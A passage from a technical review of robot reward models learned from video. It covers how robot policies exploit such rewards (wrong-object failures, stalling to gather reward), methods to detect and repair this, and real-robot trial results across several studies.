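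| Outcome | Initial share | Score | e^(2 × score) | Share × weight | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.619 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.478 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.985 | 47% |

Each new share is the weighted value divided by the total, 2.081. The shares of successes and wrong-object failures both rise, and the combined share of the other failures falls, as in the experiment.

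This is an illustration. Luo and colleagues instead reweighted the 512 individual scores until the average had risen as much as it did in training. They predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2 points. In the eight runs, success rose by 10.0 points and wrong-object failures by 10.2. The calculation underestimated the wrong-object failures, perhaps because training can create new behaviour, which reweighting cannot.

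### When stronger optimization lowers success

With the second starting policy, wrong-object failures scored 0.70 on average and successes scored 0.63. In the same simplified calculation, setting 1/β to 2 raises success from 23% to 36% and wrong-object failures from 17% to 30%. Setting it to 50 lowers success to 4%, and almost all the remaining rollouts open the wrong drawer. So even if success rises early in training, further training may not help.

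Luo and colleagues observed this reversal in a more restricted experiment. They froze the policy network and trained only a selector to choose one of 24 stored noise patterns, from which the network generated its movements. In two Robometer runs, successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4 out of 64. Wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53.

In this experiment, the reweighting rule ranked the changes roughly correctly across 26 task and reward settings, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for success. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of all 29 settings. Among the drawer settings with Robometer, the gap between wrong-object failures and the overall average predicted the size of the increase much better than AUROC did, with a correlation of 0.80 compared with 0.10.

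LIV is the only reward in this experiment that was pre-trained on human video. With a blue decoy cube, four training runs using LIV as the reward reduced correct stacks from 81 to 16 out of 256 and raised wrong ones from 72 to 177. Selectors trained on the simulator's success signal learned to stack the right cube, but their LIV scores fell. With a near-red decoy, LIV caused no clear increase in wrong-object failures.

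LIV failed differently on the drawer task. In four of six runs, its score rose clearly, but there was no clear increase in how often the policy opened the middle drawer, and it opened the upper drawer less often. Something else in the final image must have raised the score.

### Predicting the result before training

The stacking task was a stricter test because Luo and colleagues made their predictions before training. The initial policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so a wrong stack usually replaced a correct one. Wrong stacks should therefore be compared with correct stacks, not with all rollouts.

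Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position, whichever cube was there. With a near-red decoy, this bias gave opposite predictions depending on where the target stood:

| Position of the target | Score of correct stacks | Score of wrong stacks | Prediction | Wrong stacks before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.55 | 0.67 | More wrong stacks | 20% → 69% |
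| Second | 0.73 | 0.52 | No increase | 18% → 0% |

Both predictions were correct. In a third arrangement, the target stood first and the policy trained with both decoy colours. The rule predicted no increase in wrong stacks, because the same choice of position applied to both colours and Robometer's reward, taken across both, favoured the target. Wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero. Whether a reward trains the right behaviour can therefore depend on which of two places an object occupies.

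For a new task, Luo and colleagues recommend this check before training:

1. Run the initial policy once from the starting conditions that the final evaluation will use.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the candidate reward.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher average score than the rollouts they can replace. On the drawer task these are all rollouts, and on the stacking task they are the correct stacks.

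The check was right in all nine studies where training could change the whole movement-generating network, and seven of the nine predictions came before training. One training run takes 5,040 attempts, but the check needs only 120 to 512 labelled rollouts. A person can label that many by watching videos, so the check also works on a real robot.

The direction of the gap matters more than its size when comparing rewards. Under Robometer's recipe, wrong-object failures received an average reward of 0.70, compared with 0.63 for all rollouts, a gap of 0.07. With Robometer's success probability alone, the gap was 0.29, but wrong-object failures increased by about the same amount under both rewards. The training method rescales rewards, so a small gap on one scale can have as much effect as a large gap on another.

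The check can also miss problems. If the initial policy opens the upper drawer in one rollout in 500, a test of 512 rollouts will contain about one example, which is too few to estimate an average score. The person labelling the rollouts must know which failures to look for and which outcomes compete with each other.

### Putting the other drawer back

When the check fails, the reward itself has to change. Luo and colleagues removed the credit for moving the wrong object by changing the images that Robometer scored. After each simulated attempt, their software did the following:

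1. It restored the simulator to each of the eight moments that Robometer would score.
2. It returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, and left the robot and the named objects as they were.
3. It rendered the eight images again and gave them to Robometer with the same instruction.

If the arm had pulled out the upper drawer, the new images showed that drawer in its original position and the middle one still shut. The average score fell from 0.61 to 0.19 for wrong-object failures and from 0.64 to 0.61 for successes. Wrong-object failures now scored below the overall average of 0.27. With these scores and 1/β at 2, the simplified calculation lowers their share from 14.1% to about 11%.

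Training with this reward raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points. Wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 points (±3.7), which is consistent with no increase. Both results were close to those from training with the simulator's measure. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had raised wrong stacks to 69%, the three new runs ended with no wrong stacks, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, the new drawer policies succeeded about as often as the original Robometer policies but had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2%.

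Two controls help explain why the repair works. Rendering the images again without moving the objects back still produced 47 to 91 wrong stacks in 128 attempts, so the improvement came from resetting the objects. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm, failed on the drawer task because 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes had also nudged another drawer. Training with this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

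The repair requires no labelled outcomes or extra training of the reward model, but it does require a simulator that can restore and edit a scene, and software that can identify the object named in the instruction. It would probably work badly on tasks that require moving unnamed objects, such as "clear the table". It also doesn't fix other errors, so putting the upper drawer back wouldn't remove any credit the reward gives for moving the arm to the handle.

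### Other defences

#### Staying close to the initial policy

A penalty on moving away from the initial policy slows the growth of wrong-object failures but also slows learning. With the second starting policy, the average changes over five Robometer runs were:

| Training rounds | Distance from the initial policy (KL per decision) | Success | Wrong-object failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
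| 20 | 1.01 | +3.1 | +2.0 |
| 30 | 1.62 | +6.2 | +2.7 |
| 40 | 2.15 | +8.4 | +3.8 |

Whenever success had improved during training, wrong-object failures had also increased. Policies trained on better rewards moved about as far from their starting point without the same increase in failures, so distance alone does not explain it. Fluri and colleagues' theorem, which allows a similar penalty, also gives no general guarantee that staying close to the starting point is safe. Stopping training early can limit these failures, but it also gives up some of the improvement in success.

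#### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores each attempt with several models and can lower the reward when they disagree. Luo and colleagues mention ensembles but did not test one. Their results suggest that an ensemble would help little with the drawer, because Robometer and RoboReward both score wrong-object failures almost as highly as successes, so even the lower of the two scores would probably be well above average. An ensemble should help more with errors that only one model makes, such as scoring a failure as a success because of an unusual view of the gripper.

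#### Training on failures

Liang and colleagues already trained Robometer on failed attempts and on videos paired with the wrong instruction, but a randomly chosen instruction will rarely differ from the correct one only in which drawer it names. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which the robot does the same action to another object in the same scene, such as opening the upper drawer when the instruction names the middle one. Adding these examples addresses the cause more directly than adding more dropped objects or missed grasps, but they did not test this.

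Changing only how the reward uses the instruction did not work. When Luo and colleagues subtracted the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer", the difference was usually higher for wrong-object failures than for successes. Comparing the scores for two instructions can't correct the reward if the model mixes up those instructions.

#### Checking the outcome with a separate classifier

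A small classifier trained on labelled outcomes, called a verifier, worked much better. For the drawer, Luo and colleagues trained it on 384 labelled rollouts, including some from policies that had exploited earlier rewards. With the second starting policy, the average results were:

| Reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Verifier | 6 | +15.8 | −1.2 |
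| Robometer multiplied by the verifier | 5 | +15.5 | −0.6 |

Adding Robometer to the verifier made no detectable difference on this task, which weakens the case for using the general reward model at all. But the verifier needs new labels for each task, which a general reward model is supposed to avoid. One version for the stacking task used more than 2,500 labels. A policy might also learn to exploit the verifier during longer training, so someone still has to check the verifier's decisions.

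#### Measuring outcomes independently

During training, people or sensors should record whether the middle drawer opened and whether the upper one moved. This can reveal reward exploitation early enough to stop training, though it can't prevent it. Counting only successes would miss the failure in these experiments, and a rising reward would look like improvement.

The number of attempts checked also matters. In an earlier trial on the real arm, wrong-object failures rose from 22.5% to 37.5%, but with only 40 trials per policy, the difference could easily have been chance. A few videos at the end of training would be even weaker evidence. For the drawer, it seems reasonable to run the check before training, label a fixed sample of new attempts at regular intervals, and stop training if wrong-object failures begin to rise.

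### How far the evidence extends

The detailed results cover two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs for each reward, and the real-robot trials cover only the drawer. The results show that success and wrong-object failures can rise together, but not how often this happens in other homes or on other tasks. Both tasks also include a wrong object that the robot could easily choose, so the same reward might be safe on a table with only one thing to grasp.

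The connection to human video is even weaker. Robometer was trained mostly on robot data, with some human video, and RoboReward's own training used no human video. Of the rewards pre-trained on human video, VIP gave better results with a stronger planner in one simulated kitchen, while LIV led policies to stack the wrong cube in one restricted experiment. Neither result shows how such a reward would behave when a full policy trains against it for hours on a real robot.

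## What has worked on real robots

Rewards learned from video have helped real robot arms fold towels, open drawers and clean counters. Most of the trials are small, with ten or twenty attempts per policy. They also differ in how much freedom the policy had. In some, the reward only changed how much weight a policy gave to each recorded action. In others, the robot practised for about an hour and could discover any behaviour that scored well, which is a much harder test of the reward.

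### Reweighting demonstrations

Ma and colleagues tested VIP on a seven-jointed Franka arm with a single camera at the edge of the table. They recorded 20 demonstrations for each of three tasks. For the fourth, closing a drawer, they mixed 10 demonstrations with 20 failures to make learning harder. A policy then copied the recordings, giving more weight to actions that brought the scene closer to the goal (reward-weighted regression), and a person judged each test attempt by eye. Success rates over ten attempts, in percent, were:

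| Task | VIP features, plain imitation | VIP features, VIP reward | R3M features, plain imitation | R3M features, R3M reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 50 | 100 | 10 | 80 |
| Push a bottle to a line | 50 | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| Put a toy melon on a plate | 10 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Fold a towel | 20 | 90 | 0 | 0 |

Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate on any single task precisely. A policy that succeeds in nine of them has a 95% confidence interval for its success rate from about 55% to nearly 100%, so the gain on the bottle task could be chance. The margins in the paper, such as 90 ± 30, don't measure this uncertainty, because they describe the spread of single outcomes, which doesn't shrink with more attempts. Across the four tasks, however, VIP's weighting raised successes from 13 to 34 out of 40, a difference far too large to be chance.

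The comparison with R3M is harder to interpret, because the R3M policies used R3M's features as well as its reward. It is fairer to compare how much each reward added to plain imitation with the same features. R3M's reward raised successes from 6 to 15, and on the drawer task it added more than VIP's did. It added nothing on the melon and towel tasks, but plain imitation with R3M's features had also failed every trial of those, so the reward may not be the only problem.

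The robot's behavior also suggested that VIP's weighting picked out the important actions. In failed attempts at the melon task, the VIP policy at least gripped the melon, while the other policies often pushed it against the edge of the plate. On the drawer and towel tasks, the VIP policy sometimes failed at first, then succeeded on another try.

Ma and colleagues also trained VIP from scratch on the robot demonstrations alone. Policies built on this version never succeeded, and the arm's safety check stopped almost every attempt. The 20 demonstrations, at 50 frames each, contain only 1,000 images, compared with 4.3 million in the human video. The result shows that 1,000 images are too few to train the network, but not whether human video is better than an equal amount of robot video.

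None of this tests exploitation to any real extent, because the policy never practised.

V-PTR, from Bhateja and colleagues, also learned from recordings and outperformed earlier methods for learning from video, but its reward came from robot demonstrations. The team found that all current methods, including V-PTR, remained sensitive to changes in workspace height, camera angle and robot configuration.

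### Planning with DVD

Chen and colleagues used DVD's score to choose actions on a WidowX200 arm. They trained DVD on human clips and 80 robot demonstrations of each of two tasks, closing something and pushing something from left to right, in a scene with a file cabinet. For the tests, they replaced the cabinet with a toy kitchen. The arm had to close the kitchen door, a familiar action in a new scene, and push a tissue box from right to left, an action missing from the robot demonstrations. One video of a person specified each task. Successes out of 20 were:

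| Reward | Close the door | Push the box left |
|---|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 5 | 5 |
| DVD, robot clips only | 5 | 6 |
| DVD, robot clips and 2 human actions | 7 | 7 |
| DVD, robot clips and 6 human actions | 13 | 14 |
| DVD, robot clips and 9 human actions | 9 | 11 |
| DVD, robot clips and 12 human actions | 10 | 9 |

When the training data included clips of six human actions, the arm succeeded more than twice as often as with robot clips alone. That was the best of four mixtures, but someone starting a new project wouldn't know in advance which would do best. Averaged over the four, the arm succeeded in about 10 of 20 attempts on each task. When a robot video specified the task instead of a human one, the version trained only on robot clips did slightly better on the second task, with 8 successes.

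This experiment is useful mainly because it varies the amount of human video while keeping the robot demonstrations the same, which none of the other hardware experiments covered here does. The results suggest that human video helped on both tasks. Both were easy enough for random movement to succeed a quarter of the time, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested DVD only on tasks that don't need precise manipulation.

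Planning tests a reward harder than reweighting does, but less severely than practice, because a planner doesn't learn from one attempt to the next.

### Practising with a reward from human video

In *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, a different group, Mrinal Verghese and Christopher Atkeson, ran the harder test on VIP. They compared it with their own reward, which predicts how points on an object should move. They trained their reward model on Ego4D and EPIC-KITCHENS clips whose labels matched the task, without any robot video. A Franka Research 3 arm had to open a microwave, fold a cloth corner to corner, and wipe coffee grounds off a counter into a bin.

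Each policy started by imitating ten robot demonstrations. It then learned corrections to its initial behaviour over 100 practice attempts, which took 60 to 90 minutes in total. Each pairing of reward and task had three training runs, and each trained policy had 20 test attempts.

The paper gives only the average and standard deviation of each set of three runs. With 20 attempts, however, every success rate must be a multiple of 5%, and only one set of three values fits each pair of figures. The individual runs, in percent, must therefore have been:

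| Task | Initial policy | Motion prediction, three runs | VIP, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the microwave | 45 | 60, 70, 100 | 0, 10, 60 |
| Fold the cloth | 45 | 65, 75, 80 | 0, 0, 25 |
| Wipe the counter | 40 | 45, 55, 70 | 10, 25, 30 |

All nine runs with motion prediction finished better than the initial policy, and eight of the nine runs with VIP finished worse. Average success rates were 76.7%, 73.3% and 56.7% with motion prediction, and 23.3%, 8.3% and 21.7% with VIP.

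This is good evidence that motion prediction was the better reward in this setup. How much it improved on the initial policies is less certain, because each of those was tested only 20 times. The 17-point gain on the counter task could easily be chance. The initial policy for that task was also very sensitive to how the scene looked at the start of an attempt, and training on the task was unstable with both rewards.

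The goal in the cloth task was a scene with the gripper above the two stacked corners of the folded cloth. In one VIP run, the arm learned to skip the first corner, move straight to the opposite one and stop there. HOLD's policy had made the same mistake with a simulated drawer.

Verghese and Atkeson also compared the two rewards on a failed attempt to open the microwave, in which the gripper missed the handle and pulled back anyway. VIP gave this attempt some positive reward, while motion prediction gave it none because the microwave hadn't moved. They think such false rewards probably explain why the VIP policies improved for a while and then got worse.

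A robot also learned to exploit the motion-prediction reward. The reward was originally between 0 and 1 at each step, and finishing the task ended the attempt, so the robot put off finishing and kept handling the object to collect more reward. Verghese and Atkeson fixed this by subtracting 1 from the reward at every step, so that prolonging an attempt reduced the total reward.

The comparison favours motion prediction in one respect, because that method used a separate network for each task, trained on clips of people doing that task, while VIP used one general network for all three. VIP also did better in simulation than on the real arm, with 300,000 steps of practice instead of about 15,000. In simulation, it matched motion prediction at opening a cabinet and fell behind only at opening a microwave. VIP's reward may therefore contain useful information that takes more practice to extract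 than a real arm can usually get.

The simulated microwave task also included RoboReward's 8-billion-parameter model, which gives each attempt a single grade from 1 to 5. This grade trained better policies than a plain success signal, but worse ones than motion prediction, VIP or a hand-written dense reward. The result fits the general case for dense rewards, since RoboReward does not score individual steps, but it comes from only one simulated task. Verghese and Atkeson suggest combining motion prediction, which would guide each step, with RoboReward, which would grade the finished attempt.

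### Practising with rewards trained mostly on robot data

On a real arm, RoboReward's grade was enough for large improvements. Lee and colleagues tested it on a WidowX 250 with a general policy that had already learned from a large set of robot demonstrations. For each task, the policy practised for 6,000 steps, in attempts of at most 70 steps, and received a reward only at the end of each attempt. Success rates over 20 attempts were:

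| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

The person gave one point for success and nothing otherwise. On the drawer task, the policy trained with RoboReward succeeded in two fewer attempts out of 20 than the policy trained with the person's rewards. On the monkey task, RoboReward closed about two thirds of the gap between the initial policy and the one trained with the person's rewards. Neither the tasks nor the setting appeared in RoboReward's training data, so it worked here as a zero-shot reward.

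Lee and colleagues call Gemini's improvement on the drawer task minimal, which seems too harsh. Successes rose from 2 to 9 out of 20, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Gemini had badly misgraded videos of this same task, so a policy can apparently still learn something from a reward with obvious errors, as long as the reward is right often enough.

Liang and colleagues tested Robometer with the same training method. They started from π₀, a general robot policy, and let it practise for 10,000 steps on each task with the reward recipe described earlier. Measured over 20 attempts, its success rate rose from 20% to 85% at moving a bowl from a dish rack, and from 20% to 70% at putting corn in a pot and then covering it with the lid. Policies trained with RoboReward's smaller, 4-billion-parameter model reached 55% on the first task and stayed at 20% on the second.

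Liang and colleagues report an average improvement of 2.5 times for Robometer over RoboReward. That figure averages the ratios for the two tasks, about 1.5 for the first and 3.5 for the second. Across both tasks, Robometer's policies succeeded in 31 of 40 attempts and RoboReward's in 15 of 40, so Robometer's succeeded about twice as often.

Part of the gap may come from how the experiment used RoboReward's grades. The smaller model often gave top marks when the robot did something unrelated, such as picking up the wrong object. Because the software also used the grades to detect success, each such mistake both rewarded the attempt and ended it early. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, a wrong grade affected only the reward.

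In these tests, policies trained with Robometer learned to avoid moving the wrong object. In the drawer trials by Luo and colleagues, however, training with Robometer more than doubled wrong-object failures on a real arm. Both results are plausible if Robometer can tell different-looking objects apart but struggles with similar ones. A bowl in a dish rack looks quite different from the objects around it, while the upper and middle drawers of a chest look almost the same.

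Liang and colleagues also report gains in other uses:

- Practice with DreamZero, a robot policy that also predicts how the scene will change, raised success from 20% to 70%.
- On the SO-101, an arm missing from Robometer's training data, they trained policies offline on a mixture of good and poor recordings. Average success was 2.4 times that of the best alternative reward.
- Robometer selected 100 useful segments from unlabelled recordings of a two-armed robot. Policies fine-tuned on them succeeded 4.5 times as often, on average, as policies using the best alternative selection.

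The last two ratios look impressive partly because the alternatives did poorly. For example, a policy that goes from one success in 20 attempts to four has improved fourfold but still fails 16 times.

### The results side by side

The table gives success rates in percent, with tasks in the same order in every column. For DVD, "before" means the version trained only on robot clips. For VIP and R3M with weighted demonstrations, it means plain imitation with the same features. For all other entries, it means the policy before practice. The table omits V-PTR because its reward didn't come from human video.

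| Reward | Robot and tasks | Tests per figure | Before | After | Trained on human video alone? | How the policy used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIP | Franka: drawer, bottle, melon, towel | 10 | 50, 50, 10, 20 | 100, 90, 60, 90 | Yes | Weighted demonstrations |
| R3M | Same | 10 | 10, 50, 0, 0 | 80, 70, 0, 0 | Yes, with captions | Weighted demonstrations |
| DVD, 6 human actions | WidowX200: door, tissue box | 20 | 25, 30 | 65, 70 | No, robot demonstrations too | Planning |
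| VIP | Franka Research 3: microwave, cloth, counter | 20 before, 60 after | 45, 45, 40 | 23, 8, 22 | Yes | Practice |
| Motion prediction | Same | 20 before, 60 after | 45, 45, 40 | 77, 73, 57 | Yes | Practice |
| RoboReward 8B | WidowX 250: toy monkey, drawer | 20 | 5, 10 | 50, 80 | No, robot data | Practice |
| Robometer | DROID setup: bowl, corn and lid | 20 | 20, 20 | 85, 70 | No, mostly robot data | Practice |

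The rows can't be used to rank the rewards, because the robots, tasks, initial policies and amounts of practice all differ. For RoboReward and Robometer, the 20 tests measure how well a trained policy performed, not how much the result would vary if someone repeated the training. That variation can be large, since the motion-prediction runs on the microwave task ranged from 60% to 100%.

### What the trials show about human video

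Three of these rewards, VIP, R3M and motion prediction, were trained on human video alone. Of the three, only VIP and motion prediction were used for practice on a real arm, and only motion prediction made the robot better on average. The evidence for practising with a reward trained on human video alone therefore comes mainly from nine training runs in one study. The early door and pouring experiments by Sermanet and colleagues add some support, but they used videos filmed for the robot's exact task.

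Even the successful runs needed robot data to train the policy. The initial policy was trained on the ten demonstrations, which also made up half of each later training batch. Verghese and Atkeson found that this reuse kept the policy from straying too far from behaviour that worked. The robot could also do each task almost half the time before practice began.

VIP likely failed where motion prediction worked because the arm's position can raise VIP's score, while motion prediction follows only the object. Motion prediction's training clips also matched the task more closely, which probably helped. Both methods learned from Ego4D videos of people, so human video in general can't explain the difference.

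RoboReward's results show that human video isn't necessary, at least when the reward starts from a VLM and there are plenty of robot recordings to train on. Robometer's hardware tests don't show whether the human video in its training data helped.

Rewards have also tended to do worse when another group tested them. VIP went from large gains with weighted demonstrations to losses in practice, RoboReward did worse in Robometer's tests than in its own, and Robometer increased wrong-object failures in trials by Luo and colleagues. The setups changed each time, so these tests aren't replications, and two of the three groups had a competing reward. Still, the tests are a reason to discount developers' results for their own rewards somewhat.

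### What it costs to run

#### Resets

A person has to reset the scene after every attempt. In RoboReward, each policy trained for 6,000 steps, which is at least 86 attempts at 70 steps per attempt. Liang and colleagues call their robot's practice automatic because Robometer detects when an attempt has succeeded, but a person still reset the objects.

In the motion-prediction experiments, a session lasted 60 to 90 minutes. The robot moved for only about 25 minutes of that (15,000 steps at about ten per second), and computing the rewards took another 8 to 17 minutes. Most of the rest must have been spent resetting the scene and updating the networks. Comparing two rewards on three tasks, with three runs each, took 1,800 practice attempts and 360 test attempts, which helps explain why these studies are so small.

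#### Camera placement

Ma and colleagues used the same camera position for all four tasks. R3M's original tests used a different camera angle for each task, which Ma and colleagues mention as one reason their R3M policies may have done worse than in the original work. Someone who wants a robot to do many tasks from one fixed camera should probably expect results closer to those of Ma and colleagues.

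Verghese and Atkeson used two cameras but calculated the reward only from the fixed one behind the robot's shoulder. The second, on the wrist, gave the policy a closer view. Because the shoulder camera did not move, they did not need to correct the robot videos for camera motion, which they had to do for the egocentric clips.

#### Goal images

Ma and colleagues set VIP's goal for each of the four Franka tasks by averaging the embeddings of the last frames of all the task's demonstrations, so the robot had to finish the task many times before VIP could compute a reward. This adds little work when the demonstrations already exist, but it makes VIP less useful for a task the robot can't yet do.

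Motion prediction needs no goal image, but somebody has to collect suitable human clips for every new task.

#### Computing time

RoboReward runs once per attempt, so its speed hardly matters. Motion prediction takes 5 to 10 seconds per attempt on two RTX 4090 graphics cards. Verghese and Atkeson also tried a diffusion model that predicted motion more accurately, but decided the improvement wasn't worth the longer wait.

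Each task needs its own motion-prediction network, with 560 million parameters. Training it takes 12 to 48 hours on the same two cards, compared with at most an hour and a half of practice on the robot.
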